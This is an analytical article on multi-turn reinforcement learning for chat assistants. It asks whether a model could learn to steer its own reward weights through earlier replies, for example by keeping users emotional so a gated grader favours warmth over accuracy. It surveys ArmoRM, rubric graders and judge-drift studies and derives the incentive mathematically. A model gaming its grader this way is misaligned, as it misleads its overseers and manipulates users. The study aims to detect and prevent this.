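# Can a language model steer the weights of its own reward through earlier conversation turns?

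## How a conversation is scored during training

Developers train chat assistants in stages. A language model first learns to continue text, then learns from examples to answer as an assistant. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the model further. The model writes replies, the replies are rated, and an update makes the highly rated ones more likely. Researchers at first treated each reply as a separate exercise, but since about 2024, researchers and developers have increasingly applied the procedure to whole conversations. Each later reply is then rated in the context of the model's own earlier replies, which gives the model some influence over its own rating.

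Suppose a user says their employer has just dismissed them and asks how long they have to bring a claim. The assistant opens with several sentences about how frightening and unfair this must feel, then gives the deadline. The user replies in the same emotional tone and asks a second question, about notice pay. The assistant's second reply is kind but gets the amount partly wrong. A grader, meaning whatever produces the score (a trained model, a person or a simulated user), rates that second reply 0.4 for accuracy and 0.9 for warmth. In a businesslike exchange, this grader weights accuracy at 70 per cent and warmth at 30 per cent, so the reply scores 0.55. In an emotional exchange, it swaps the weights, and the same reply scores 0.75.

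Accuracy and warmth are reward components, and the percentages are their reward weights. The figures are invented, and the swap may be right if the user was distressed from the start. But the assistant's first reply supplied much of the emotion the grader responded to. If training credits some of the extra 0.20 to that first reply, emotional openings become more common whether or not they help anyone. We can call this reward-weight steering, meaning learned behaviour in which earlier replies shift later reward weights toward components the model scores well on, because the shift raises reward. Whether it can arise depends on how conversations are scored during training.

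### Policy, reward and grader

A policy is a rule that gives each possible reply a probability, given the history (everything in the conversation before that reply). The language model being trained is a policy. It gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or piece of a word), and the probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. The reward is a number assigned to a reply or a conversation, and training changes the policy to increase its expected reward.

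For most of what people want from an assistant, no formula yields that number, so developers fit a reward model to human choices. As Lambert (2026) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, they usually take a language model and add a small final layer that turns its reading of a text into a single score. The training data are pairs of replies to the same prompt, with a note of which one a rater preferred. The Bradley-Terry model, an old statistical model of paired comparisons, links scores to choices. If reply A has score a and reply B has score b, then

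P(A preferred to B) = exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b)))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives A a 73 per cent chance of being chosen. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the rater's actual choice. If the rater chose A, the loss is 0.31, and the fitting procedure moves the two scores slightly further apart. If the rater chose B, the loss is 1.31, and the procedure pushes the scores the other way nearly three times as strongly. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores settle where they best predict the choices.

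Scores of 7 and 6 would have given the same 73 per cent, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Both replies in a pair answer the same history, so a reward model that added five points to every reply in tearful conversations would fit the comparisons as well as one that added nothing.

The other common grader is a language-model judge, a general-purpose model given written instructions for rating. Lambert reprints a well-known judge prompt with instructions to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore length and the order of the answers. The prompt doesn't specify how much each quality should count. Any weighting happens inside the judge model as it processes the conversation, and nothing in the prompt keeps that weighting constant across conversations.

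### From scores to a changed policy

The reinforcement learning step requires a measure of how much better or worse a reply was than what the policy would usually have written. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the algorithm in most of the conversational work below, computes this from several replies that the policy writes to the same prompt. The grader scores each reply, and the algorithm subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation to get the reply's advantage. For example, four replies with scores 5, 6, 6 and 7 have advantages of about −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. The parameter update then makes every token of the last reply somewhat more likely and every token of the first somewhat less likely. A cap limits how far one batch of samples can move the policy, and a penalty discourages it from drifting far from a frozen copy of the starting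 model.

The five points for tearful conversations would also cancel out here, but only if all four replies answer the same history. Scores of 10, 11, 11 and 12 would then produce the same advantages as 5, 6, 6 and 7.

### Single replies and whole conversations

In single-turn training, the conversation history comes from a dataset. It may contain many assistant replies, but these came from people, other models, or an earlier version of the same model. The policy adds one reply and receives a score, and the episode ends. The current policy cannot affect the histories it is given.

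In multi-turn training, the policy replies, a user responds, both texts join the history, and the policy replies again. The user is normally played by another language model, called a user simulator. In *MIMESIS* (2026), a recent system of this type, the simulator stays frozen while the policy learns, and the two produce a group of complete conversations for each task. The update skips the user's words because the policy did not write them. GRPO then compares whole conversations within a group, although their histories differ from the second turn on.

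Simulated users are older than large language models. *Towards End-to-End Reinforcement Learning of Dialogue Agents for Information Access* (2016) describes an agent that helped users find an entry in a database and learned from a scripted user. At the end of each dialogue, the simulator gave the agent up to 2 points if the right entry was among the top five results and −1 for a failure. It also subtracted 0.1 for each turn. This reward was close to objective because it depended mainly on whether the agent found the right entry, but open conversation has no such entry to check.

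*Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) makes the case for bringing the approach to modern assistants. It argues that raters often cannot judge a reply until they have seen how the conversation continues. A chatbot that lacks information may do better to ask the user a question than to answer at once, but a rater who sees only the question and the rival answer cannot tell which is better. The paper therefore uses preferences between complete conversations. In its main experiment, one language model taught a topic to another, which played a student with a preferred way of learning that the teacher did not know. Gemini Ultra, then a leading Google model, chose the better of two finished lessons. A baseline model learned from comparisons of two alternative replies at a single point in the conversation.

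With models of 3 billion parameters, Gemini Ultra chose the lessons of the teacher trained with a whole-conversation reward model over the baseline's in 82 per cent of comparisons. For the paper's own algorithm, which works from preferences directly, the figure was 95 per cent. With models a quarter of the size, the figures were 55 and 72 per cent. Gemini Ultra had also supplied the training preferences, so the results measure how well each method fits that judge, which Lang and colleagues say was their aim. The results show that whole-conversation training scores much better with a whole-conversation grader, but not whether students would learn more.

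The method spread quickly in 2025 and 2026. *CollabLLM* (2025) scores a reply by simulating possible continuations of the conversation and rating them. *UserRL* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) provides eight training environments with simulated users, for tasks such as travel booking and persuasion. A survey, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), describes how simulated users progressed from cooperative to vague, emotional and persona-driven, with reward models added to capture each new kind of behaviour. Much of the published work uses small open models, from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters, but commercial developers use the method too. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), NVIDIA trained its Nemotron 3 Super model in 21 environment configurations, including multi-turn dialogue.

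Training an assistant against a simulated user can make it better for real users, but its reward can also rise without any benefit that people notice. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested this with 283 people. They trained otherwise identical assistants against different simulators, in conversations of at most five exchanges. The assistant trained against a language model told to role-play a user earned higher rewards in training, yet people preferred it to the untrained version only 51 per cent of the time, which is no better than chance. When the simulator was instead fine-tuned on real users' messages, people preferred the trained assistant 58 per cent of the time.

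*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026) describes the set-up closest to the scene with the dismissed employee. In one version, an external judge rates each reply given the history so far, and the assistant learns to maximise the average rating over the conversation. In another, the simulated user rates the reply itself, producing a hidden assessment with a score from 1 to 5 before it writes its next message. The two versions produced about equally good assistants, but the second needed less than half the computation, which gives developers a solid reason to adopt it. In that second version, the same model reacts to the assistant and grades it, so a reply that changes the simulated user's mood also changes the state of the grader.

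### Which turn gets the credit

A conversation yields either a reward for each turn or one score for the whole, and the algorithm has to turn this into credit for individual replies. The central quantity is the return, the sum of rewards over the conversation. Counted from turn t onward it is

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

where r is the reward at each turn and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. Lambert notes that training on human feedback usually sets γ to 1, so that nothing is discounted. For a conversation of three turns with rewards 0.2, 0.6 and 0.7, and a judge who would give the whole of it 0.6, the common schemes assign the following credit before any comparison with other conversations:

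| Scheme | Turn 1 | Turn 2 | Turn 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each turn keeps its own reward | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Return from the turn onward (γ = 1) | 1.5 | 1.3 | 0.7 |
| Average reward, shared equally | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One score for the whole conversation | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

The opening reply received the lowest immediate reward. In the first row, its credit is just that immediate reward. In the other three, its credit also increases with later rewards, whether the opening raised them by drawing out a useful fact or by changing the grader's criteria. The choice of scheme therefore determines whether steering can earn the opening more credit.

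Developers have good reasons to avoid the first row, where each turn keeps its own reward. Qian and colleagues found that this made the signal too sparse and often led training to collapse. A clarifying question also has no value until the user answers it. Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Clarify by Reinforcement Learning Through Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning*, teach assistants to ask such questions by giving the finished conversation one reward and crediting it equally to every turn. Where the assistant chooses how many questions to ask, they add that the reward must shrink with each one. Without that penalty, the assistant could keep asking forever, since each answer improves its chances of getting the final reply right. Asking questions for this reason is a harmless example of a policy using early turns to make a later turn score better.

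Giving every turn equal credit is crude, because a good conversation may contain a bad reply. *EIBench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in a setting where the target is the user's emotional state. Its simulated user has two scores, one for negative emotion and one for the relationship with the assistant, and the reward is how far both have moved toward the scenario's target by the end of the conversation. Each turn then gets a correction, added to the conversation's advantage, equal to the improvement in the user's state at that turn minus the conversation's average improvement per turn. The corrections sum to zero, so they move credit between turns without changing the conversation's overall credit. On a scale where 0 is the user's starting state and 100 is the target, an 8-billion-parameter model scored −22.4 before training, −4.9 after training with equal credit, and +22.4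 after training with the correction. Similarly, *Towards Better Agents for Multi-Turn User Interaction* (2026) combines the final task result with credit from the user's next reaction.

Training can also use the return from a given turn onward without a simulator. Jiang, Samanta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Iterative Policy Optimization* that faithful simulated users are hard to build. Their method instead deploys the assistant, logs its conversations, and computes the return that followed each reply. A reward model learns to predict that return from the history and the reply, and ordinary single-turn training uses the prediction as the score. The developers then deploy the new policy and collect more conversations. Each training step looks like the safe case because it uses a logged history, one reply and one score. But the score includes predicted reward from later turns, so a reply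 that made those turns easier to score well on would still earn credit for doing so.

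## Reward weights that depend on the conversation

In the example of the dismissed employee, one reply scored 0.55 in a businesslike conversation and 0.75 in an emotional one, because the grader changed how much accuracy and warmth counted. Graders of this kind share a formula:

R(h, y) = w₁(h) r₁(h, y) + w₂(h) r₂(h, y) + … + wₖ(h) rₖ(h, y)

Here h is the history, y is the reply, rᵢ is the reward component for quality i, and wᵢ is its reward weight. The weights are normally non-negative and sum to one, so R is a weighted average of the component scores. The gate is the part of the grader that turns the history into weights. In the example, it swaps the weights of 0.7 and 0.3 when the history becomes emotional.

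The history enters this formula twice, through the component scores and through the weights. The scores have to depend on it, because nobody can tell whether "three months" is accurate without knowing the question. A grader with constant weights would still work, so a history-dependent gate needs some justification.

The usual reason for varying the weights is that different requests call for different priorities. In *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) say that safety should count heavily for a prompt that could easily draw out a dangerous answer, but much less for a request for help with a mathematics problem. They consider fixed weights too rigid to handle both.

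Suppose a grader scores only safety and helpfulness, and a user asks how to make a nerve agent. A refusal scores 1.0 for safety and 0.1 for helpfulness, while working instructions score 0 and 0.9. If safety counts for 30 per cent, the instructions score higher overall, by 0.63 to 0.37. At 80 per cent, the refusal scores higher, by 0.82 to 0.18. Suppose another user asks a mathematics problem, and the grader compares a correct solution with a flawed one. Both score 1.0 for safety, and their helpfulness scores are 0.9 and 0.3. With safety at 80 per cent the totals are 0.98 and 0.86, so the two would tie if the correct solution's safety score came out 0.15 too low because the problem mentioned a missile. A fixed weight of 50 per cent ranks both pairs correctly, so these invented numbers don't show that the weights must depend on the conversation. But that weight halves the gap between the two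 solutions compared with scoring helpfulness alone, and a good compromise gets harder to find as the number of components grows.

### How ArmoRM sets its weights

Wang and colleagues built ArmoRM (Absolute-Rating Multi-Objective Reward Model) on this idea. It has 19 components, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The history and the reply pass through Llama 3 8B, an open language model from Meta that already had some training as a reward model. At the last token, the model produces a hidden state, a long list of numbers that depends on all the text before it. A linear layer converts that list into 19 scores. Wang and colleagues fitted this layer to eight datasets in which replies have separate grades for different qualities, such as 1 to 5 for truthfulness. They prefer such grades to pairwise choices because a choice records only which reply won, so a pair graded 1 and 5 looks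 the same as a pair graded 2 and 3.

Next comes a correction for length. Most of the 19 scores rise with verbosity, and since the weights cannot be negative, the total would inherit that tendency. ArmoRM therefore replaces each score with

rᵢ′ = rᵢ − λᵢ × (verbosity score)

where Wang and colleagues choose each λᵢ so that the corrected score has no rank correlation with verbosity across a reference dataset. The correction holds on average over that dataset, and need not hold within one particular kind of conversation.

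The gate itself is a small network with three hidden layers of 1,024 units. Its input is the hidden state at the last token of the prompt, before the reply begins, so a reply cannot influence its own weights. The network produces 19 numbers, z₁ to z₁₉, and a softmax function turns them into weights:

wᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + … + exp(z₁₉))

The weights are positive and sum to one, so a history that raises the weight on one quality must lower the weight on others. The final score is the sum of the 19 corrected scores, each multiplied by its weight.

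Wang and colleagues trained the gate with the Bradley-Terry loss on ten datasets of pairwise choices, keeping everything else fixed. Both replies in a pair answer the same prompt, so they share the same weights, and the loss depends only on the weighted differences between their component scores. The gate therefore learns to put weight on the components that separate preferred from rejected replies to that sort of prompt. Suppose nearly all replies to sad messages score high on warmth, and small differences in warmth also determine which of them people prefer. The gate will then move weight to warmth, and nearly every reply to a sad message will get a higher total. For those replies, the effect resembles a reward offset that depends only on the history, like the five points for tearful conversations.

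On RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model picks the better of two replies, ArmoRM scored 89.0. An ordinary Bradley-Terry model built on the same base model scored 83.6, and a model with 340 billion parameters scored 89.3. ArmoRM beat the ordinary model by 4.4 points on safety questions and 10.9 on reasoning, the two areas in the original argument. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate, though, because ArmoRM also had different training data and used 19 scores instead of one.

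Wang and colleagues define the prompt to include context from previous conversation turns. The hidden state that feeds the gate therefore depends on the whole conversation so far, including the assistant's earlier replies. In multi-turn training, the policy writes those replies, so it partly determines the gate's input. Wang and colleagues tested how well ArmoRM ranks fixed replies but did not train a policy against it, so their results don't show how a policy would respond.

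### When the weights are set

How much a policy can influence its reward weights depends on when a system computes them and from what text. Some systems compute them before training starts. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (Ban, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) trains image generators with gates that are either on or off. A language model labels each of 10,000 prompts as strict, neutral or open, and the reward for adding nothing unrequested applies only to strict prompts. A request for a country road in an Impressionist style leaves room for a passer-by or some flowers, so the gate stays off. Two of the researchers labelled 400 prompts by hand and agreed with the classifier on 89.5 per cent of the strict-or-not decisions. The gate may be wrong on about one prompt in ten, but the image generator cannot cause these errors, because the prompts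 are labelled before it produces anything.

*Writer-R1* (2026) applies the same principle to open-ended writing. Each prompt gets its own rubric, a written list of scoring criteria, which stays the same for every response and across policy updates.

Weights can also last across requests. In *MultiScale Contextual Bandits for Long Term Objectives* (Rastogi, Saito and Joachims, 2025), an upper-level policy chooses how to combine signals such as clicks, likes and purchases for a given user. A lower-level policy acts under that combination for many requests, while the upper level learns from slower outcomes, such as whether the user comes back. The mathematics treats contexts as independent draws, so it leaves out the possibility that the lower-level policy's past behaviour affects which combination it faces next.

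A conditional reward model can change how it weights different criteria without a separate list of weights. *InternLM2 Technical Report* (Cai, Cao and colleagues, 2024) uses one to reconcile preferences that can conflict. The condition is a system prompt, an instruction placed before the text, which varies with the kind of task. The policy can't influence the kind of task if the training data determine it, but if a classifier inferred it from the running conversation, the policy's earlier replies would be part of the classifier's input.

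Other systems also compute the weights each time they score something. *Mecellem Models* (Uğur, Göksu and colleagues, 2026) uses a gate much like ArmoRM's for Turkish legal text, with five scores weighted according to the prompt. *Mix- and MoE-DPO* (2025) trains the policy directly on preference pairs, with an input-dependent gate over several reward functions.

*A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) gives the general form of a weighted rubric as a sum of criterion scores, each multiplied by a weight. This is the formula above with written criteria in place of fixed components. In *MetaRubric* (2026), the policy receives a prompt with its conversation context, and a judge marks each criterion in the prompt's rubric as met or unmet. *EvoRubrics* (2026) trains the rubric writer alongside the policy, so the weights for the same query can change during training.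 *Focal Reward* (2026) cites other methods that adjust weights to the state of training, for instance to how much the policy still has to learn on each objective. Adjusting weights this way gives an early reply no direct way to influence the weights applied later in the same conversation.

In some graders, even the reply under evaluation can affect the weights. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a DeepSeek judge that is instructed to write criteria specific to the query and context, with a weight for each, before it gives scores. The judge has already read the reply when it writes those weights. *AdaJudge* (2026) feeds features of both prompt and answer into a routing network, although the network mixes three ways of summarising the text, not named qualities. For such graders the weight is w(h, y), and a policy could shift it within a single reply.

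| System | What supplies the weights | When | Can the policy's earlier replies affect them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban and colleagues | Classifier labels for each image prompt | Once, before training | No |
| *Writer-R1* | A rubric for each writing prompt | Once per prompt, then reused | No |
| Rastogi and colleagues | An upper-level policy | Once per user or similar context | No, by assumption |
| Wang and colleagues | A gate network reading the prompt | At each scoring | Yes, in multi-turn training |
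| *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* | The judge, in writing | At each scoring | Yes, in multi-turn training |

### New weights at every turn

*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Han and colleagues, September 2026) describes an emotional-support system whose reward weights depend on the conversation history during live multi-turn training. The method, CARE (Context-Adaptive Rubric Evolution), divides empathy into cognitive empathy (understanding the person's situation), affective empathy (recognising and validating feelings) and proactive empathy (helping the person move forward). At each assistant turn, a rubric generator reads the dialogue so far, including the assistant's own earlier replies. It writes three weights that sum to one, with detailed criteria for each kind of empathy, and a judge model uses them to score the candidate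 replies.

Huang and colleagues trained the generator on 1,500 example rubrics and then on 2,800 pairs of replies that human annotators had compared. They rewarded the generator when its rubric scored the preferred reply higher, and when the order of its three weights matched the support strategies in that reply. On 166 new pairs, the generated rubrics scored the preferred reply higher 59.4 per cent of the time, scored the two replies equally 11.5 per cent of the time and scored the other reply higher 29.1 per cent of the time. So the weights are a fairly rough guide to what people want at a given moment.

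The generator's parameters stay frozen once policy training begins, but the reward weights it outputs still change with every new turn of the conversation.

Three of the published cases give an idea of how much the weights can affect the score. For a user torn over a possible break-up, the generator gave cognitive empathy the top weight, 0.40. For a parent who blamed themselves for a son's withdrawal, it gave affective empathy 0.45, cognitive 0.30 and proactive 0.25. For a user with a leaking pipe and an unhelpful brother, it gave proactive empathy 0.45, cognitive 0.30 and affective 0.25. The reply about the pipe averaged 3.5 out of 5 on the cognitive and proactive criteria and 2.5 on the affective ones, for a weighted score of 3.25. Under the parent's weights, the same marks would give 3.05. That difference of 0.2 is modest on a five-point scale, but training uses GRPO, which rescales rewards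 within each group and can make small differences matter.

The changing weights seemed to help. Huang and colleagues trained a second policy with the same turn-by-turn criteria but a constant weight of one third on each kind of empathy. On SentientBench, which tests support for simulated users whose emotions evolve, this policy scored 64.2 and succeeded in 34 per cent of conversations, while CARE, with its varying weights, scored 91.4 and succeeded in 72 per cent. This is good evidence that constant equal weights hurt performance in this setting, but it comes from simulated users and a single judge in the same DeepSeek family as the one that scored replies in training. In a separate test, 15 annotators with backgrounds in psychology chose CARE's replies 51.5 per cent of the time, against about 24 per cent for each of two earlier methods, but that test did not include the constant-weight policy.

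The weights also change systematically with the conversation. The weight on affective empathy is largest in early turns, then declines, and the weight on cognitive empathy overtakes it at around turn 8. Negative user emotions shift weight toward affective empathy. A policy that is good at validating feelings would therefore score better while the user stayed upset. Huang and colleagues plot the weights by turn and by emotion but don't show how they change during policy training. A steady rise during training in the weight on the policy's best component would be a warning sign.

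All six candidate replies at a turn share one rubric, so changing the weights could benefit a reply only through credit for later turns. Huang and colleagues fitted CARE into two existing training procedures, one of which, MICA, aims to assign credit across long dialogues. They did not test for steering, but they warn that an adaptive reward can make a policy more persuasive as well as more supportive, and they recommend watching for manipulation.

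### Graders without a gate

Most of the graders in the previous section return a single number and have no gate to inspect. Their weights are implicit, and we can define them by asking how much the total score moves when one quality changes and the others stay put:

implicit weight of quality i, given h = (change in total score) / (change in quality i)

For a small change, this is the partial derivative of the score with respect to rᵢ. If the grader uses the weighted formula, it equals wᵢ(h) exactly.

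The dismissed employee's second answer, which scores 0.4 for accuracy and 0.9 for warmth, illustrates the procedure. Suppose someone corrects only the amount of notice pay, raising accuracy to 0.9. In the businesslike conversation, the total rises from 0.55 to 0.90. Dividing this gain of 0.35 by the 0.5 increase in accuracy gives an implicit weight of 0.7 on accuracy. In the emotional conversation, the total rises from 0.75 to 0.90, so the implicit weight is 0.3. The corrected reply gets 0.90 in both conversations because its accuracy and warmth scores are equal, so moving weight between them doesn't change the total.

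Real measurements are harder. An edit seldom changes only one quality; adding a sentence of sympathy, for example, also makes the reply longer. Accuracy or warmth must be measured independently, and the weight depends on the scale of that measure. The sensitivity may also vary with the reply, since a judge might deduct a lot for the first factual error and little for the third. Scoring a single reply under two histories isn't enough to determine the weights, because a higher score in the emotional conversation could come from an offset that raises every reply's score equally. Separating the weights from the offset requires scoring at least two replies under both histories.

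*Step-Audio-R1.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes a grader that removes part of this ambiguity. The grader compares the policy's reply with a reference reply to the same multi-turn history, with or without a rubric. If the history raises or lowers both replies' scores by the same amount, the comparison doesn't change, but a shift in the grader's implicit weights can still change which reply wins.

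A grader's prompt determines how much of the conversation it sees. *SKG-Eval* (2026) prints two prompts that instruct OpenAI's GPT-4o to rate a reply from 1 to 5. One includes only the user's latest message and the reply. The other includes the full conversation and tells the judge to look for a reply that addresses the current message, agrees with what came before and is factually sound. Neither specifies how much each quality should count. With the shorter prompt, the judge can't see the assistant's earlier replies, but it can still see some of their effects. In the opening example, the user answered in the emotional tone that the assistant had set, so a judge that saw only that message would still see the emotion.

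### How far history moves a judge

*AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) is the largest direct test of how conversation history affects judges' yes-or-no verdicts. It asked 12 models from five providers whether code was ready for production, whether forum comments were appropriate and whether meals were healthy. Each of 63 items appeared either in a fresh conversation or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier questions with answers presented as the model's own. Those answers were 90 per cent "no", 90 per cent "yes" or evenly split. The experiment repeated each condition ten times, for a total of 84,088 calls.

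Conversation history moved verdicts by about five percentage points on average, and the most common answer changed in 15.3 per cent of comparisons. The shift was 13.5 points on the items a model answered least consistently in a fresh conversation, and 4.1 points on items that always got the same answer there. Five earlier turns shifted verdicts as much as 50 did. Temkit tested nothing shorter than five, so fewer turns may be enough. Temkit also measured token probabilities in two small models, and in one of them the effect kept growing between 5 and 50 turns.

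That average combines verdict shifts of 11 points after mostly negative histories, 10 after balanced ones and 5 after mostly positive ones. Balanced histories had almost as much effect as mostly negative ones, which suggests that much of the shift comes from having made a run of judgements at all. The direction of the shift is also unclear. Temkit describes the overall drift as toward "no", but by the paper's formula, the negative score after a history of noes means that "no" became less likely. In the token-probability test, both kinds of skewed history made "yes" more likely.

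Temkit also had two small models review code after a 50-turn history with five skewed turns placed at the start, at the end, or spread throughout. The shift was nearly the same each time, between 36 and 39 points. But the skewed turns may have contributed little in any position, because a balanced history alone moved those two models by 30 and 45 points on the same kind of item. The result is therefore weak evidence that an early turn has as much influence as a recent one.

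The most relevant condition for a chat assistant is a control that replaced the verdicts with 50 ordinary factual questions and answers. One of the two models shifted by 5 points, too little to distinguish from chance, and the other by 18. An assistant's earlier replies are usually closer to those factual answers than to a string of verdicts, so the main experiment probably overstates how much neutral text moves a judge. However, Temkit did not train a policy to optimise these histories, and a policy rewarded for moving the judge could search for text that moves it far more than the average history does. Temkit's main remedy, a fresh conversation for every item, has limited use here because a grader of multi-turn dialogue often needs the earlier turns to judge the reply.

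Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026), in *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, found that a single earlier exchange can change a model's decisions. They gave eight models decision problems designed to trigger biases such as the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how long things take. Each problem came alone, after a neutral user message, or after a user message that showed a bias. On a scale where 1 is the strongest possible bias, adding a neutral message raised the bias of seven models by 0.02 to 0.09 and lowered that of the eighth, Claude 3.5 Haiku, by 0.10. Biased messages often had less effect than neutral ones, and models did not pick up the particular bias a message showed. The study measured decisions rather than grades, but if graders behave similarly, the text that changes their grades most may not resemble the change it produces, and a person reading the conversation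 could easily overlook it.

Longer conversations do not always distort a model's judgement more. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) measured how far models favour their own answers when they judge medical conversations. The preference was present with 2, 4, 6 and 8 turns visible, and across all models it showed no clear trend with length. Individual judges differed, and GPT-5.6 Sol's preference rose from 0.77 ranks at two turns to 1.20 at eight. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines the narrower problem of a judge that can see its earlier score when it judges again, for example as a label on a revised draft. Seeing the score makes the later judgement less independent, and a grader that rates every turn with its previous ratings in view is exposed to the same problem.

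None of these studies measured how a reward model's score or a gate's weights change when the assistant's earlier replies vary and the final reply stays fixed. The experiment would be easy to run with ArmoRM, since its code and model are public and anyone can print its 19 weights for two versions of the same conversation.

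## When training rewards an early turn for shifting later weights

A gate that responds to the policy's own words gives the policy some influence over its score. Training has to reward that influence before it becomes a habit, and for that, five premises must hold:

1. The grader reads text that the policy wrote earlier in the conversation.
2. The reward weights respond to that text.
3. Training credits an early reply with the rewards of later turns.
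4. The policy scores higher on some reward components than on others.
5. The policy writes weight-shifting replies often enough for training to reinforce them.

The mathematical tools below are standard, but their application to history-dependent weights is original, as are the two-component condition and the worked example. These results show what training would reward, not what any training run has produced.

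### What reaches the grader

Developers could hide the policy's earlier replies from the grader, but those replies would still affect what the user writes next. Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, ran some of their multi-turn training with user questions that came in a fixed order from existing dialogues, so the assistant's replies could not change the next question. The replies still accumulated in the history. If developers both fixed the questions and hid the earlier replies, the grader would be unable to tell whether an answer to "and what about the other one?" was any good.

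It is less certain that the weights respond strongly enough. Temkit's judges moved only modestly on average, and neutral text probably moves them less. But if a weight-shifting reply doesn't lower the immediate reward, even a small shift toward a higher-scoring component increases the return.

### How the policy gradient credits an early reply

Let xₜ be the user's message at turn t, hₜ the history up to and including that message, and yₜ the policy's reply. The reward for the turn is the weighted sum of component scores, w(hₜ)·r(hₜ, yₜ). The policy is trained to increase J, the expected sum of these rewards over a conversation.

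Lambert derives the standard update from the probability of a whole episode. For a conversation, the logarithm of that probability is

log P(conversation) = log P(x₁) + Σₜ log π(yₜ | hₜ) + Σₜ log P(xₜ₊₁ | hₜ, yₜ)

where π is the policy and the other two terms describe the user. Changing the policy's parameters changes only the middle term. The gradient, written ∇, is the direction in which a small change of parameters raises a quantity fastest. For J it is

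∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(yₜ | hₜ) × (total reward of the conversation) ]

where E is the average over conversations that the current policy produces. Rewards from before turn t contribute nothing to the credit for yₜ. They were already settled when the policy wrote it, and the gradient terms for all possible replies to one history average to zero. That leaves

∇J = E[ Σₜ ∇log π(yₜ | hₜ) × Gₜ ]

Gₜ = w(hₜ)·r(hₜ, yₜ) + w(hₜ₊₁)·r(hₜ₊₁, yₜ₊₁) + …

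The reply yₜ can affect the weights only from the next turn on, because hₜ ends before yₜ begins, while hₜ₊₁ and every later history contain it. If yₜ moves weight toward a component on which later replies score well, Gₜ rises and the update makes yₜ more likely. A discount factor γ makes each later reward count for less but doesn't change the mechanism. A single score for the finished conversation can reward yₜ in the same way, since its weights depend on everything before the last reply.

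The gate's output enters this formula only as part of the number Gₜ, so the update doesn't need a gradient through the gate. The gate could be a neural network, a written rubric or a person. Freezing the gate's parameters and blocking gradients through it therefore doesn't remove the incentive. The policy can learn to shift the weights without an internal model of the gate, as long as replies that shift them tend to precede higher rewards.

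This derivation does not apply to training that credits each reply only with its own score. But *Beyond Single-Turn* (2025), a survey of multi-turn interaction, reports that single-turn methods often bring little benefit, or even do harm, when a conversation runs over several turns.

### Logged histories, own histories and whole conversations

Gao and colleagues compared several ways of training on dialogues, and the differences between them determine whether an early reply can profit from later weights. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model in dialogues of up to five turns. A 70-billion-parameter Llama played the user, and ArmoRM, the gated reward model with 19 components, scored the finished conversation. GPT-4 then compared each trained model's dialogues with those of the original model on 500 test prompts. Four of the versions use essentially the same update rule:

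| Version | Source of the history before the trained reply | What follows the trained reply | Can the reply profit from later weights? | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last reply, logged history | A dataset | Nothing | No | 51.5% |
| Last reply, own history | The current policy | Nothing | No | 54.2% |
| Any reply, logged history | A dataset | The policy finishes the conversation | Yes | 54.2% |
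| Any reply, own history (REFUEL, the paper's method) | The current policy | The policy finishes the conversation | Yes | 56.6% |

When the conversation history comes from a log and training scores one reply, the policy cannot influence the weights of its own reward, because the gate's input is complete before the policy writes anything.

Training on logged conversations doesn't guarantee that an early reply gets no credit for later turns. If the policy finishes the conversation from a logged starting point, the first reply it writes there earns credit for the turns that follow. Scoring replies by predicted return, as Jiang and colleagues do, has the same effect. They prove that a new policy does at least as well as the old one over whole conversations if, at every history, its replies have at least as high an expected return as the old policy's, assuming the old policy would write the rest.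 The theorem holds whatever produces the return, so steering the weights would count as an improvement if it raised the return.

Suppose instead that the policy writes its own histories but training is myopic, so each reply earns credit only for its immediate reward. An early reply then gains nothing from later turns, so training does not reward planning to steer, though the policy could still drift toward steering.

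*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a small test of whether myopic training produces a myopic agent. The agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Cooperating lowers its reward by 0.5 now and raises it by 1 on the next move, so an agent that learns only from immediate reward should defect. A plain policy-gradient method passed the test. Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the value of each action, failed in three of five runs and kept cooperating 80 to 90 per cent of the time. An agent that usually cooperates also usually collects the benefit of its previous cooperation, so its estimate of the value of cooperating is too high.

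A chat policy could drift for a similar reason. If warm replies mostly occur in conversations that the policy has already made emotional, and the grader scores those conversations generously, warm replies will have higher average scores. Comparing only replies that share a history removes this correlation, but comparing replies across a mixed batch does not. Drift could also happen more simply, because the same parameters produce every turn. Training in emotional histories makes later replies warmer and may also make openings warmer, which then produces more emotional histories.

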